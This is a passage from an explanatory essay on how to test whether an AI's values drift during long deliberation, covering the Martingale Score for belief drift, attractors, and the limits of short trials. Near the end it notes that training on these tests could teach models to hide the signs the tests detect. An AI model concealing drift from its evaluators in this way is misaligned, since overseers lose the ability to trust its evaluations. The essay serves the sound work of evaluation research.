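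This design can't test the most dangerous arguments, which are flawed but convince everybody, including the researchers. Researchers can plant a flawed argument only if they have recognised the flaw.

### Were the changes predictable?

A fifth design tests the rule that people shouldn't be able to foresee which way new evidence will move them. He and colleagues applied it to six language models that reasoned about forecasts, value questions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and whether a conference would accept research papers. Another model read the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed from 0 to 1 at each step. The researchers then fitted

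b_after − b_before = β₀ + M × b_before + error,

where M is the Martingale Score. If the starting belief says nothing about the direction of the change, M is zero. A positive M means that models tend to move further towards the side they already favour.

When models reasoned alone, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and type of question. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for value questions. These changes are per step and could compound. If the value-question average applied at every step, two beliefs that started ten percentage points apart would be about 27 points apart after ten steps. Instructions to think critically lowered the overall average only from 0.075 to 0.072.

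In debates between two copies of one model, none of the 18 scores for forecasts differed clearly from zero. For value questions, 17 of 18 scores were positive, but only four clearly so. Higher scores on forecasts also went with lower accuracy, which is evidence that the score measures a real fault. He et al. couldn't show the same link for paper acceptances, and value questions have no right answers to check the scores against.

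The score would also miss some of the drift that Hugh fears. If every run moved five points towards total happiness wherever it started, M would be zero, and only β₀ would show the shift. An attractor usually makes M negative, because beliefs on both sides move towards it. If confidence in the promise changed by the rule in the two-view example, M would be −0.025 and β₀ would be 0.005, which puts the attractor at 0.2. Researchers should therefore report both numbers. They should also measure each starting belief twice, because if a single measurement happens to be too high, the next one will probably be lower, which can look like a pull towards the middle.

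When the measurements begin matters too. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked a small Llama model the same multiple-choice question, with its earlier answers visible. In the example they show, the model's average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, so a test that began at the sixth answer would have missed most of the shift. They note that a stable average is necessary for the rule to hold but doesn't prove that it does.

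### What the tests can't rule out

Even a good result on all five designs would leave considerable doubt. Value questions have no answer key, so researchers have to rely on indirect signs, which may share a fault. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly warns that the mistakes of AI agents doing safety research may be the ones human reviewers are least likely to notice, and that people may combine correlated results into an overconfident conclusion. If one model plays Hugh, summarises the deliberation and rates the beliefs in it, five tests may provide little more evidence than one.

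Short trials are also poor at detecting rare or slow changes. Suppose none of 100 relays, each with 30 hand-offs, permanently abandons the promise. That is 3,000 hand-offs without a failure, but the true failure rate could still be about one in a thousand hand-offs. At that rate, a relay with a thousand hand-offs would have a 63 per cent chance of permanently abandoning the promise.

People who take part in a long deliberation may endorse its result because their values have already drifted. With language models, researchers can save the original version and use it to judge the result. For human deliberation, they can ask participants beforehand to write down which changes would alarm them, and show a record of the deliberation to similar people who took no part. The saved model and the outsiders haven't drifted yet, but reading the record could persuade them too.

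Developers could also weaken the tests by training on them. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models to reduce the early drift, and He and colleagues suggest using the Martingale Score as a training goal. Such training may improve the models' reasoning, but it could also teach them to hide the signs the tests are meant to detect. Developers would need to keep some tests out of training to use them later as evidence that Hugh's values had survived.
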